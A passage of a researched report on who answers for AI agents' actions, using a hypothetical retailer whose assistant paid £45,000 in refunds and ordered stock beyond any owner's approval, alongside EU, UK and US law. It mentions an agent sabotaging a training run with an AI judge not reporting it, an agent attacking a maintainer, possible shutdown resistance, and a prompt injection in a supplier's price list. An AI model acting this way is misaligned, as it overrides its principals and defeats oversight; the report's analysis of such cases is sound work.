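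Companies have some time to work this out, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties for Annex III systems, originally due to start in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Transparency rules for AI that deals with people or generates content have applied since 2 August 2026, so they could already cover the assistant's emails to customers.

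### When a new purpose makes a company the provider

Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer can take on a provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Changing the purpose is especially easy with an agent, because it may take only a one-sentence instruction.

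Suppose Brackwater had bought the assistant from a vendor that sold it for customer service and stock control, and managers in Ireland began using it to rank drivers. Brackwater would become the provider of a high-risk system in the vendor's place. The vendor would have to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give Brackwater access for testing. However, a vendor owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and vendors have an obvious reason to specify this. Without that help, Brackwater would have to show that software it could not examine met the Act's requirements, so it would probably have to stop using the assistant to rank drivers.

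A few requests from one department could therefore change the whole company's legal position. Under Brackwater's arrangements, the three use-case owners and the company's lawyers might not hear about those requests. It is also unclear how much use it takes to "modify the intended purpose". DLA Piper argues that whoever decides how to use a general tool such as Microsoft Copilot defines its purpose for these rules. That makes sense when a company adopts the tool for recruitment, but less so when an employee asks one ill-judged question.

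CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, wants the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose becomes a provider, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on this and on what counts as a substantial modification. Both matter for agents, since adding a tool or replacing the model might be a substantial modification.

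Article 25 also limits how freely a high-risk agent can find its own tools. The provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or service used in it, specifying what information and help the supplier will give. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. If an agent connects to a new commercial tool mid-task, the provider has no such agreement with the supplier, so it would have to restrict the agent to suppliers approved beforehand.

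### What deployers must do

A company that uses a high-risk system for its stated purpose remains a deployer and has a shorter list of duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and if it may present a risk, suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities
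- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- inform workers before using the system in their workplace, and inform people when it makes or helps make decisions about them

The oversight duty resembles the rule in responsibility charts that anyone held accountable must have authority. A junior analyst who could watch the driver rankings but not stop them would not meet it. But the law places the duties on the company and leaves it free to organise its own resources. The company can appoint one overseer for the whole assistant or a different one for each use, and still leave the plan as a whole without an owner.

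The legal minimum of six months may be too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic took seven months to discover the fourth of its cybersecurity test incidents, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence before discovering an incident.

These duties would not have applied to the coffee machine plan, because refunds, purchase orders and stock settings are not Annex III uses. Brackwater could lose £45,000 without the high-risk rules applying. The Act mainly addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so companies that copy its categories for their internal approvals may overlook agents whose only risk is financial.

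### Taking refund records into purchasing

Data protection law applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Under the principle of purpose limitation in EU and UK law, a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Brackwater collects refund records to handle complaints and return customers' money, so it needs to check whether the assistant may also use them to decide what to buy.

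A company can reuse data for some new purposes without asking people again. Article 6(4) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lists five factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one, and UK law has a very similar list. The table applies these factors to two ways the assistant might use refund records in purchasing.

| Factor | Counting refunds to decide which kettles to reorder | Sending a supplier the names and complaints of customers who returned its kettles |
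|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since both deal with faulty goods | Weaker, if the supplier wants to dispute the returns |
| Context in which customers gave the data | They would expect a shop to learn from returns | They dealt with Brackwater, not the manufacturer |
| Nature of the data | Totals for each product | Names and free text, which may mention an injury or illness |
| Consequences for customers | Practically none | The supplier might contact them or challenge their claims |
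| Safeguards | The assistant needs no names | Hard to add, because the supplier wants to know who complained |

The first use is almost certainly compatible. The second probably isn't, and Brackwater would normally need the customers' consent for it. But the assistant might treat both as reasonable steps in a plan to "sort out the kettle problem". Checking tool permissions wouldn't reliably separate them either, because both begin with reading the same refund records.

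It is less obvious whether the coffee machine plan breached purpose limitation. The assistant sent 60 customers' addresses to a supplier they had never heard of, but the customers had given their addresses to have a coffee machine delivered, and the supplier was going to deliver it. The bigger problem is that Brackwater had no agreement with the supplier on how it would protect the addresses or when it would delete them.

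The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on its early views of agentic AI in January 2026. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the report is not formal guidance, but it does show which risks concern the regulator. One is that companies will set purposes too broadly in order to permit open-ended tasks. "Helping managers with whatever they ask" would be a clear example. The ICO also warns about agents that have access to databases they don't need, and about agents that unintentionally use or infer sensitive information. An assistant that reads complaints could easily infer such information, for instance by concluding from several returned kettles that a customer has trouble gripping things.

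The ICO holds organisations responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or deploy, so Brackwater could not blame the assistant's choice of steps. The ICO also finds that an agent's design affects how the law applies. Brackwater could therefore give the purchasing side a tool that returns only the number of refunds for each product, which the assistant could use freely because the data would contain no names. Brackwater should take the same care with the assistant's memory, because a customer's complaint is still personal data after the assistant saves it as a note.

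This approach works only for purposes somebody has thought of in advance. A company has to judge whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one before it reuses the data, but an agent may come up with the new purpose seconds before acting on it. For combinations nobody has assessed, the agent should have to ask someone first, ideally a person who knows data protection law.

### American agencies and banks

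The US government's use-case inventories have a similar weakness. Agencies update them once a year, but an agent can take on a new use in an afternoon. Sources also disagree on how many use cases the inventories contain. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives about 2,133 for 2024, while GovExec gives 1,757, so the total either grew by 69 per cent the next year or slightly more than doubled.

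Suppose an agency buys an assistant to manage help-desk tickets, a common use that OMB lets agencies report as part of a group. A manager then asks the assistant to recommend which disputed benefit payments to stop, and staff follow nearly all of its recommendations. The new use is high-impact under OMB's memorandum M-25-21 because the assistant's output is now a principal basis for stopping people's payments. The agency must therefore report it separately, even though it hasn't changed the software or written a new description.

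This test works better than one based only on documents when the purpose changes, because it depends on what the agency does with the output. If an agency cannot properly reduce the risks of a high-impact use, OMB requires it to stop using the AI. But the memorandum tells agencies to keep their safeguards proportionate to the risk of the *intended* use, and somebody still has to notice that the use has changed. Agencies' judgements already differ, since FedScoop found substantial variation in how they disclosed high-impact uses. No later memorandum appears to have replaced M-25-21.

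American bank supervisors have traditionally had banks inventory models rather than uses. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk (SR 11-7) defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. Banks were to keep an inventory recording each model's purpose, its actual or expected use and any restrictions. The definition fits an agent less well than a credit score, which is an estimate with a stable purpose. If Brackwater were a bank, its three agents could share one inventory entry because they run on the same language model, and that entry would not show what they could do together.

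The EU's AI Act relies partly on banks' existing controls. A financial institution that deploys a high-risk system meets the Act's monitoring duty by following the governance rules it already has under financial law, and it keeps the system's logs with its other regulatory records. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but any gap in a bank's own rules carries over to its monitoring of AI systems. Singapore's new AI risk guidelines for financial institutions have not yet been tested in practice.

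### Foreseeable uses or declared uses

All these rules are easier to apply to software with a few fixed purposes. For a general-purpose agent, people disagree about whether the provider should assess every use it could foresee or only the uses it declares. In the EU, the argument centres on paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines.

Under that paragraph, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, particularly when those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service doesn't help if the provider's advertising promotes them anyway. DLA Piper sees this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers advertise their products for recruitment and public sector decisions.

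One argument for including foreseeable uses is that a vendor selling an agent for any office task profits from that breadth and knows far more than its customers about how the agent behaves. If only declared uses counted, the vendor could sell to recruiters while its terms ruled out recruitment, and each customer would become a provider without the means to fulfill a provider's duties. The argument is stronger for agents than for ordinary software because an agent may reach a high-risk use through its own plan. In that case, an assessor can learn more from what the agent is able to do than from its documented purpose.

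EU lawmakers have already used a foreseeability test elsewhere. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that postponed the high-risk duties, also bans certain AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as systems whose providers lack reasonable safeguards where such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. Providers don't have to prevent every possible misuse. Realistic failure modes can also make a system high-risk for regulated products, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

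BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues for counting only declared uses. BSA, a software industry association, says that general-purpose systems can serve so many purposes that no provider can rule out every foreseeable high-risk one. It argues that paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines would thus replace a test of purpose with a test of capability, making nearly every general-purpose system high-risk. BSA adds that Article 25 already gives responsibility to whoever changes the purpose. This identifies one provider who can see and control the change, which the original developer may not know about.

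The Act's wording gives this side considerable support. It defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside that purpose. The ban on sexual images can also support BSA's case, because it shows that lawmakers write in a foreseeability test when they want one. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

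BSA's members would bear much of the cost of a broad rule, and its paper overstates what the draft says. Under paragraph 12, a system's classification as high-risk depends on how the provider presents it and whether the provider sets consistent limits, as well as on whether it is capable of a high-risk use. For this reason, abeldantas calls the industry's reading a straw man in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. Still, "broadly applicable" describes almost every office assistant on sale, and the draft is unclear about how many exclusions would be enough. The Commission closed its consultation on 23 July 2026, according to Borak (2026) in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, and BSA was still pressing for changes in September.

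The Commission's approach seems better for agents sold to the public, provided that reasonable limits are enough to satisfy it. A provider can't foresee every request, but it can decide which tools to include, which tasks to block and what to promise in its advertising. BSA is right that responsibility should move to a customer who deliberately defeats those limits.

The two positions are closer for an agent built in-house, because the company that declares the purposes also controls the tools. Brackwater told its managers that the assistant would help with whatever they asked, and under paragraph 12 that description could make the assistant high-risk from December 2027. Adding "except evaluating staff" to the instructions would help, but any manager could still ask it to rank staff. Removing drivers' names from the order records that the assistant reads would make the exclusion much harder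 to get around.

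## Legal responsibility shared among many people and companies

The AI Act mostly sets duties for companies to meet before a system causes harm. Afterwards, anyone who has lost money or been injured needs somebody to claim against. A court can often hold a company liable without determining which of its employees should have prevented the harm. Deciding who deserves the blame is harder, especially when an agent has combined the work of several people.

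### Why blame is hard to place

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, now a standard difficulty in ethics. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Brackwater's £45,000 of refunds arose similarly. Three owners agreed to limits, the in-house team connected the tools and the deliveries manager made a request, and most of these contributions were reasonable by themselves.

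Thompson held each official responsible for their own contribution and for what they knew or should have known, even if others contributed too. Thompson rejected the ideas that the person at the top answers for everything and that blame belongs only to the group. By that standard, Brackwater's in-house team has the most to explain, because it chose to give one agent all twelve tools without submitting a new form. But several other people would still be partly at fault, so this approach doesn't give the company a single owner.

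In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of shared responsibility to computing and described three more barriers to accountability. People treat software faults as unavoidable, they blame the computer, and software companies keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. She proposed remedies including clear standards of care and, for some software, strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm without proof that it was careless.

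Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, divide the problem of many hands into four forms. Responsibility may spread across teams in one company, across companies in a supply chain, or as agents create further agents. A supplier may also be powerful enough to avoid responsibility by setting its own terms. Brackwater's problem is mostly among its own teams, a form that Nguyen and colleagues consider fixable with existing methods, such as allocating responsibility clearly and tracking what the system does.

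*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes the ordinary rule that the operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer may answer for one that doesn't. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can leave a responsibility gap. His reason was that neither the operator nor the manufacturer can fully predict or control a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. Brackwater's assistant raises the same difficulty, because nobody told it to respond to late deliveries with refunds.

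The main reply is that someone still chose to use an unpredictable machine and could have limited what it could do. Brackwater couldn't have predicted this plan, but it could easily have predicted that an agent able to pay refunds might pay too many. One of the experts Nguyen and colleagues interviewed compared AI to a dog, whose owner you sue if it bites you. That is a good reason to make the owner pay, but a weaker reason to blame the owner, who may have taken every sensible precaution.

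When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. At Brackwater, the person blamed would be the deliveries manager. Meta and Amazon both drew attention to an employee's mistake after their incidents.

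Sometimes the nearest person did have control. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But the investigators also criticised Uber's safety management, and prosecutors did not charge the company, so Elish's concern was reasonable too. A useful test is whether the person had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. The deliveries manager never saw the plan and had no authority over refunds.

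### Rules made for employees and human agents

In law, an agent is a person who acts on someone else's behalf and under their control, and both must consent to the arrangement. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rules. Courts don't have to follow the Restatement but often do, and English law has many similar rules. Brackwater's assistant is not a legal person and can't consent, so it is not an agent in this sense. An official comment on the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them, so the rules for people can apply only by analogy.

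The best-known rule makes an employer liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. The scope covers work that the employer assigned or could control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Geistfeld (2024), who examines employers' liability for sexual assaults at work, finds that this test of motive dominates American law. Under this test, misconduct for wholly personal reasons falls outside the scope, even if the job created the conditions for it.

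A Brackwater driver who borrows a van to visit a friend might be acting outside the scope of employment. The assistant never has personal reasons for acting, so a test based on motive would either cover everything it does or make no sense for it. This could matter after a prompt injection attack, such as a hidden instruction in a supplier's price list to send out the customer contact list. A clerk who was bribed to obey the instruction would be serving their own interests, while a clerk who was deceived might believe the request came from Brackwater. The assistant would have neither motive for a court to examine.

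A deeper problem is that this rule holds an employer liable for an employee's wrong, but software owes nobody a legal duty. Strictly, there may be no wrong for Brackwater to answer for, even when a person who did the same thing would have been negligent.

A claimant can avoid this problem by suing the company for its own carelessness. A principal is liable for negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. A casebook on H2O, a platform for free legal textbooks, gives the example of someone who hires a pizza driver known to drive blindfolded. This rule transfers well to software. Brackwater chose the model, connected the payment tool and set no daily ceiling. But the claimant must show that these choices were careless, which is harder if every department followed its own rules.

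An agent rented from a vendor resembles a worker whom one employer lends to another. In *Tarron v. Bowen Machine & Fabricating Inc* (2010), the Arizona Supreme Court describes the usual arrangement, in which a "general" employer sends an employee to do some work for a separate business, the "special" employer, without intending to end the employment. When the worker causes harm, courts look largely at who controlled the work that caused it.

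In a 1946 English case, a harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver negligently injured someone. The House of Lords held the harbour board liable because the stevedores could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. Brackwater would likewise tell a rented agent what to do, while the vendor's model and software largely determined how the agent did it, which suggests that the vendor might be liable. English courts can also hold both employers liable for one worker's negligence, as the Court of Appeal did in *Viasystems* in 2005, when it split the cost equally.

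But neither company employs the agent, and their contract will usually determine which of them bears a loss, often in the vendor's favour. The rule also applies only when there are two employers. If Brackwater's customer service department "lends" its refund tool to the operations assistant, the tool and the assistant still belong to the same company.

Other rules cover delegation. A human agent who is authorized to appoint a subagent, and does so, is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. For example, a building manager hired to look after a shop might hire a security guard and be responsible to the shop's owner for the guard's mistakes. When an AI supervisor agent passes work to Brackwater's refund agent, the supervisor can't be held responsible, so responsibility goes straight to Brackwater. The rule would work better if the supervisor belonged to an outside company,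 because that company could agree to take responsibility for any agents its software created.

Under the Restatement, two or more people can also appoint one agent as its coprincipals. The three use-case owners whose tools the assistant combined do not fit this description, because they are employees of the same principal, Brackwater, and never appointed the assistant together. Agency law can establish which company the supplier is dealing with without distinguishing between that company's departments.

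The analogy is more useful for contracts. Suppose Brackwater regrets the £4,800 order and tells the new supplier that the assistant had no authority to place it. Actual authority depends on what an agent reasonably believes the principal wants, and it is unclear how a court would decide what the assistant believed. Apparent authority depends on what the supplier reasonably believed because of something Brackwater did. Brackwater gave the assistant an email account and the ability to place orders, so the supplier would have a good argument that the order was binding.

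Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority, because it ends only when the supplier can no longer reasonably believe the agent may act for Brackwater. A company that switches off an agent, or takes away its permission to buy, should therefore tell the suppliers the agent dealt with.

### Knowledge divided among departments

Some offences and civil claims depend on what a company knew or intended. A company has no mind, so courts need rules for deciding whose knowledge counts as the company's.

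In the leading English case, *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price after running out of the cheaper packets. The store manager had failed to check. Tesco could avoid conviction if it had taken all reasonable precautions and the offence was due to "another person". The House of Lords accepted that the manager was another person, because only those who directed the company, such as its board, counted as the company itself. This rule tends to favour large companies, because their directors are further from daily work than the owner of a corner shop.

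An American court took almost the opposite approach in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. One customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by giving a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew. The appeal court agreed and upheld convictions over 31 withdrawals, reasoning that companies should not escape liability by dividing their work into small parts.

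The case resembles Brackwater's refunds, since each cheque was below a limit that the total exceeded. But prosecutors also had to prove that the bank broke the law wilfully, and they had other evidence of its indifference to the rules. And in 2010, a federal appeal court in Washington refused to let the government combine employees' knowledge in this way to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

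The two approaches could give different results for the coffee machines that Brackwater's website kept selling. The IT department had a ticket about faulty returns in the stock count, the warehouse system showed no machines, and customer service had the complaints. If a claim depended on Brackwater knowing that it was selling machines it didn't have, a court following the Tesco approach would look for someone senior enough who knew this, and might find nobody. If the court instead combined the departments' knowledge, it would probably find that Brackwater knew.

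The assistant did bring these facts together. If it had then left the machines on sale, a customer might argue that Brackwater knew as soon as the relevant records were in the assistant's memory. Courts have not settled this. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew, because the software could only follow the programmer's instructions. That reasoning is hard to apply to an agent that makes its own plans.

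UK law has moved away from the Tesco rule, one type of offence at a time. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation can be guilty because of how it managed its activities, if senior management played a substantial part in the failure. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 makes an organisation guilty when a senior manager commits certain economic crimes while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Senior managers include people with a significant role in running a substantial part of the organisation, so Brackwater's head of purchasing might count. The government introduced a bill in 2025 to extend the senior manager rule to other crimes.

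The 2007 Act comes closest to fitting Brackwater's failure, because it takes into account how the organisation worked as a whole, but it covers only deaths. The 2023 rule still requires a senior manager to have committed the offence, so if the assistant misled customers and no manager knew, the prosecution might have nobody to identify. The 2023 Act's offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025, also covers fraud by less senior employees and outside contractors, but it still requires a person or company to have committed the fraud.

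### Current rules on harm caused by AI

In civil claims, courts and lawmakers have generally refused to treat software as a separate wrongdoer. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. Another page of the website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

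Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

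The amount was small and the decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Because the claim was for negligence, a company with evidence of careful testing might have had a better defence. The chatbot only gave information, whereas Brackwater's assistant pays money and places orders, but it is hard to see why a court would be more forgiving towards a company whose software did more. The tribunal didn't have to decide which Air Canada team was at fault, because Moffatt's claim was against the airline.

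California has put a similar principle into a statute. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule helps claimants, but defendants can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether somebody else was partly at fault.

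These remaining defences still allow much of the original argument. Under the statute, Brackwater could not tell a Californian court that its assistant had acted alone, but it could argue that no reasonable retailer would have foreseen the plan. It could also blame the model's vendor, which could in turn blame Brackwater's instructions.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes that less of a problem for injured people. It covers products, including software, that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

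Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning and the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Brackwater's separate approval forms included no question about such combinations. The directive also makes allowance for the difficulty outsiders will have in understanding the technology. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption, and good logs would help.

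If several companies are liable for the same damage, each can be liable for all of it. Suppose a connected coffee machine overheats and burns a customer because of faulty software, and a court awards €9,000. The customer could collect the full amount from either the machine's maker or the software's maker. Whichever company paid could then try to recover a share from the other under national law. No contract can take away the customer's right to claim. However, a company that builds a small firm's software into its product may agree not to recover money from that firm.

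Brackwater could itself be liable in Ireland for the machines the assistant ordered. If the machines came from outside the EU and Brackwater was the first to supply them in the EU, it would probably be their importer. The directive makes importers liable when the manufacturer is based outside the EU. The assistant could have made Brackwater responsible for the safety of machines that nobody in purchasing had checked by choosing a new supplier.

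The directive would not cover the £45,000 loss. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. It does not cover financial loss without one of these harms. Other national laws still apply, but the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

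California's case against OpenAI may test how courts treat agents that cause harm outside the company. The state sued on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the attack on Hugging Face and alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

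The complaint names two OpenAI entities and up to 100 unidentified defendants, but no employee. It attributes the attack to an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. By contrast, Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's alleged harms to the public, including children, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. But as head of the company, Altman is unlikely to have planned or supervised each task.

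### Whether an agent could bear responsibility

Even if no employee deserves the blame, the agent is poorly suited to take it, because whoever is accountable must explain what they did and face the consequences. Brackwater's assistant could produce an explanation for the refunds, but it might not be the real one. The assistant has no money of its own to repay, and switching it off would protect Brackwater but would not be a punishment that the assistant had reason to fear.

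Nguyen and colleagues conclude that some accountability is impossible to achieve because AI systems lack the capacities it requires. They drew on 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews to identify 20 conditions that can prevent accountability, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source tool for running agents.

Their main example is an OpenClaw agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent used a human-seeming identity, and nobody could identify its operator for more than a week. About a quarter of the comments the maintainer saw took the agent's side. The agent later posted an apology, then immediately went on submitting code to other projects. A person who did this might have damaged their reputation and had to stop.

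The figure of 17 is less specific to OpenClaw than it seems. Three of the questions are about whether the AI is a legal person, has the characteristics of a natural person, or can understand and learn from consequences. Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning would lead to the same answers for almost any AI system. They also acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous one. Their question about nominal responsibility, which is whether the person who is formally responsible has the authority to intervene, is more useful to a company. None of Brackwater's three owners had that authority in the case of the £45,000.

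When nobody can hold an agent accountable, Nguyen and colleagues suggest making people liable regardless of fault or restricting where companies use such agents. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, explains why liability alone may not be enough. The risk of losing their job or professional standing can deter a human operator from misconduct, but when an agent acts, the consequences fall on the people and companies around it. Deciding who pays after a failure therefore doesn't settle how to prevent the action.

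DeBardeleben considers the objection that nobody expects an autopilot or a medical device to be accountable, so regulating the companies should be enough. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but argues that companies have to turn their liability into controls that work before an agent acts. One of the main proposals is that the process proposing an action should not be its only approver or auditor. A second model may be a poor check if it has the same disposition as the first. In simulated tests by Anthropic, an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge that shared the objection declined to report the sabotage.

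An agent with something to lose might be easier to deter, but DeBardeleben warns that it might also resist being shut down or hide its mistakes to protect its position. This is a strong reason not to create punishments for software, especially when ordinary spending limits would have prevented most of Brackwater's loss.

Leibo and colleagues argue for giving some agents a limited legal personality. In their view, personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that societies can divide up for practical reasons. An agent could be allowed to make contracts and be subject to sanctions without having a vote or anyone believing it is conscious. There is a precedent in maritime law, where a claimant can sue a ship itself when its owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies, and a court can seize and sell the ship to pay the claim. A court might similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its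 software.

The personhood proposal is mainly for agents with no identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Requiring every agent to have a named owner would be simpler, but Leibo and colleagues doubt it would be enough. Owners may die or hide, and those who remain may argue that they could not have foreseen what the agent did. Strict liability would deal with the foreseeability argument without creating a new kind of legal person. It wouldn't help when no owner can be found, so the case for personhood is strongest for those agents.

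Ships are also easier to seize than agents, because a ship is in one place and has a resale value, while software can exist in many copies and an agent may hold almost no money. A company could assign its risky work to an agent with £100 in its account and tell injured customers to sue the agent. Any law that made agents liable would therefore need to require them to hold enough money or insurance to pay claims, and keep known owners liable too. Brackwater's assistant has a known owner, so making it a legal person would only add a defendant that could not pay.

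### From the company to the employee

The table shows how these rules would apply to some possible consequences of Brackwater's plan if some of the 60 machines went to customers in Ireland after the new directive took effect.

| What goes wrong | Who probably pays | What Brackwater still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays £45,000 in refunds, many of them unwanted | Brackwater, unless a contract lets it recover money from a vendor | Who should have limited the total |
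| An apology email promises a customer a £50 voucher by mistake | Brackwater | Who approves what the assistant may promise |
| The new supplier leaks customers' addresses | Brackwater, the supplier or both | Who should have checked the supplier |
| A defective machine burns a customer in Ireland | The manufacturer, and Brackwater if it is the importer | Who decides whether to import a product |

Customers have little reason to care about the last column. A company usually has more money than its employees and is more likely to be insured, so it is the obvious one to sue. A court may examine what particular employees did if that helps prove carelessness, but it can also find that the company's whole system was careless, and it does not have to appoint an owner for the next plan.

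An employer can sometimes pass a loss on to an employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords allowed an employer to recover damages from a lorry driver whose careless reversing had injured a colleague. The decision was unpopular, and British insurers later agreed not to pursue such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. Even without that agreement, Brackwater would first have to show that a particular employee broke a duty, which could be difficult because the three owners followed their forms and the deliveries manager made a sensible request.

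Outside special regimes, such as the rules for senior managers in banks, the law can thus make Brackwater pay without specifying which employee should have been in charge. The directors have to decide that themselves, preferably before the next request, so that the owner has a chance to prevent a loss rather than only explain it afterwards.

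## Comparing possible units of ownership

To name an owner before the next request, Brackwater's directors have to choose a unit of ownership, the thing each owner is responsible for. They currently use the use case. They could instead choose an agent, a single task, a system, a business process, the platform that agents run on, or a senior executive's area of responsibility.

### Seven tests

The coffee machine plan suggests seven tests for a workable unit:

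- It exists before the action, so that the owner can prevent a loss.
- It covers every action, including those that nobody listed, such as the change to the data feed.
- It leads to one person.
- That person can see the action and stop it in time.
- An investigator can read the owner's name from the record.
- It still works after the owner changes jobs.
- It costs little enough to run for thousands of tasks.

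Some of these tests conflict. A broad unit, such as everything under one director, easily covers every action, but the director sees very few of them. A narrow unit, such as one task, lets its owner see more of what the agent does but takes more work to set up. The fourth test deserves the most weight, because an owner who can't see or stop an action has no more influence on it than anyone else.

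### Use cases and agents

Government agencies and firms such as PwC Singapore already assign owners by use case. Under this approach, Brackwater has three owners for the late deliveries, but none of them owns the whole plan. At worst, all three can prove that they kept to their approved limits while the company loses £45,000. The use case is still a good unit for an agent with fixed steps, because the register already exists and staff understand it.

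Assigning an owner to each agent closes some of the gaps. Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent's identity to a named owner who oversees its setup and behavior. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes this ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which is a signed permission that expires at a set time, or earlier if the owner withdraws it.

Brackwater might make the head of its in-house AI team the owner of the operations assistant. One person would then be responsible for every refund, order and setting, and could switch the assistant off. But the head of the AI team has no basis for deciding which customers deserve refunds, and would have to answer for whatever 40 managers asked the assistant to do.

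This unit also depends on how engineers build the software. If the team replaced the assistant with a supervisor and three specialised agents, each with its own owner, the same plan would have four owners, and responsibility for the £45,000 would change.

### One task under a mandate

A company can also name an owner for each task, using a mandate that records who authorised the task and within what limits. Signed mandates are most developed in online payments. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to establish who authorised an agent's purchase and who is accountable if it goes wrong. Google launched it with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

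Suppose Brackwater's head of purchasing wants an agent to buy coffee machines but won't be available to approve the final order. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go like this:

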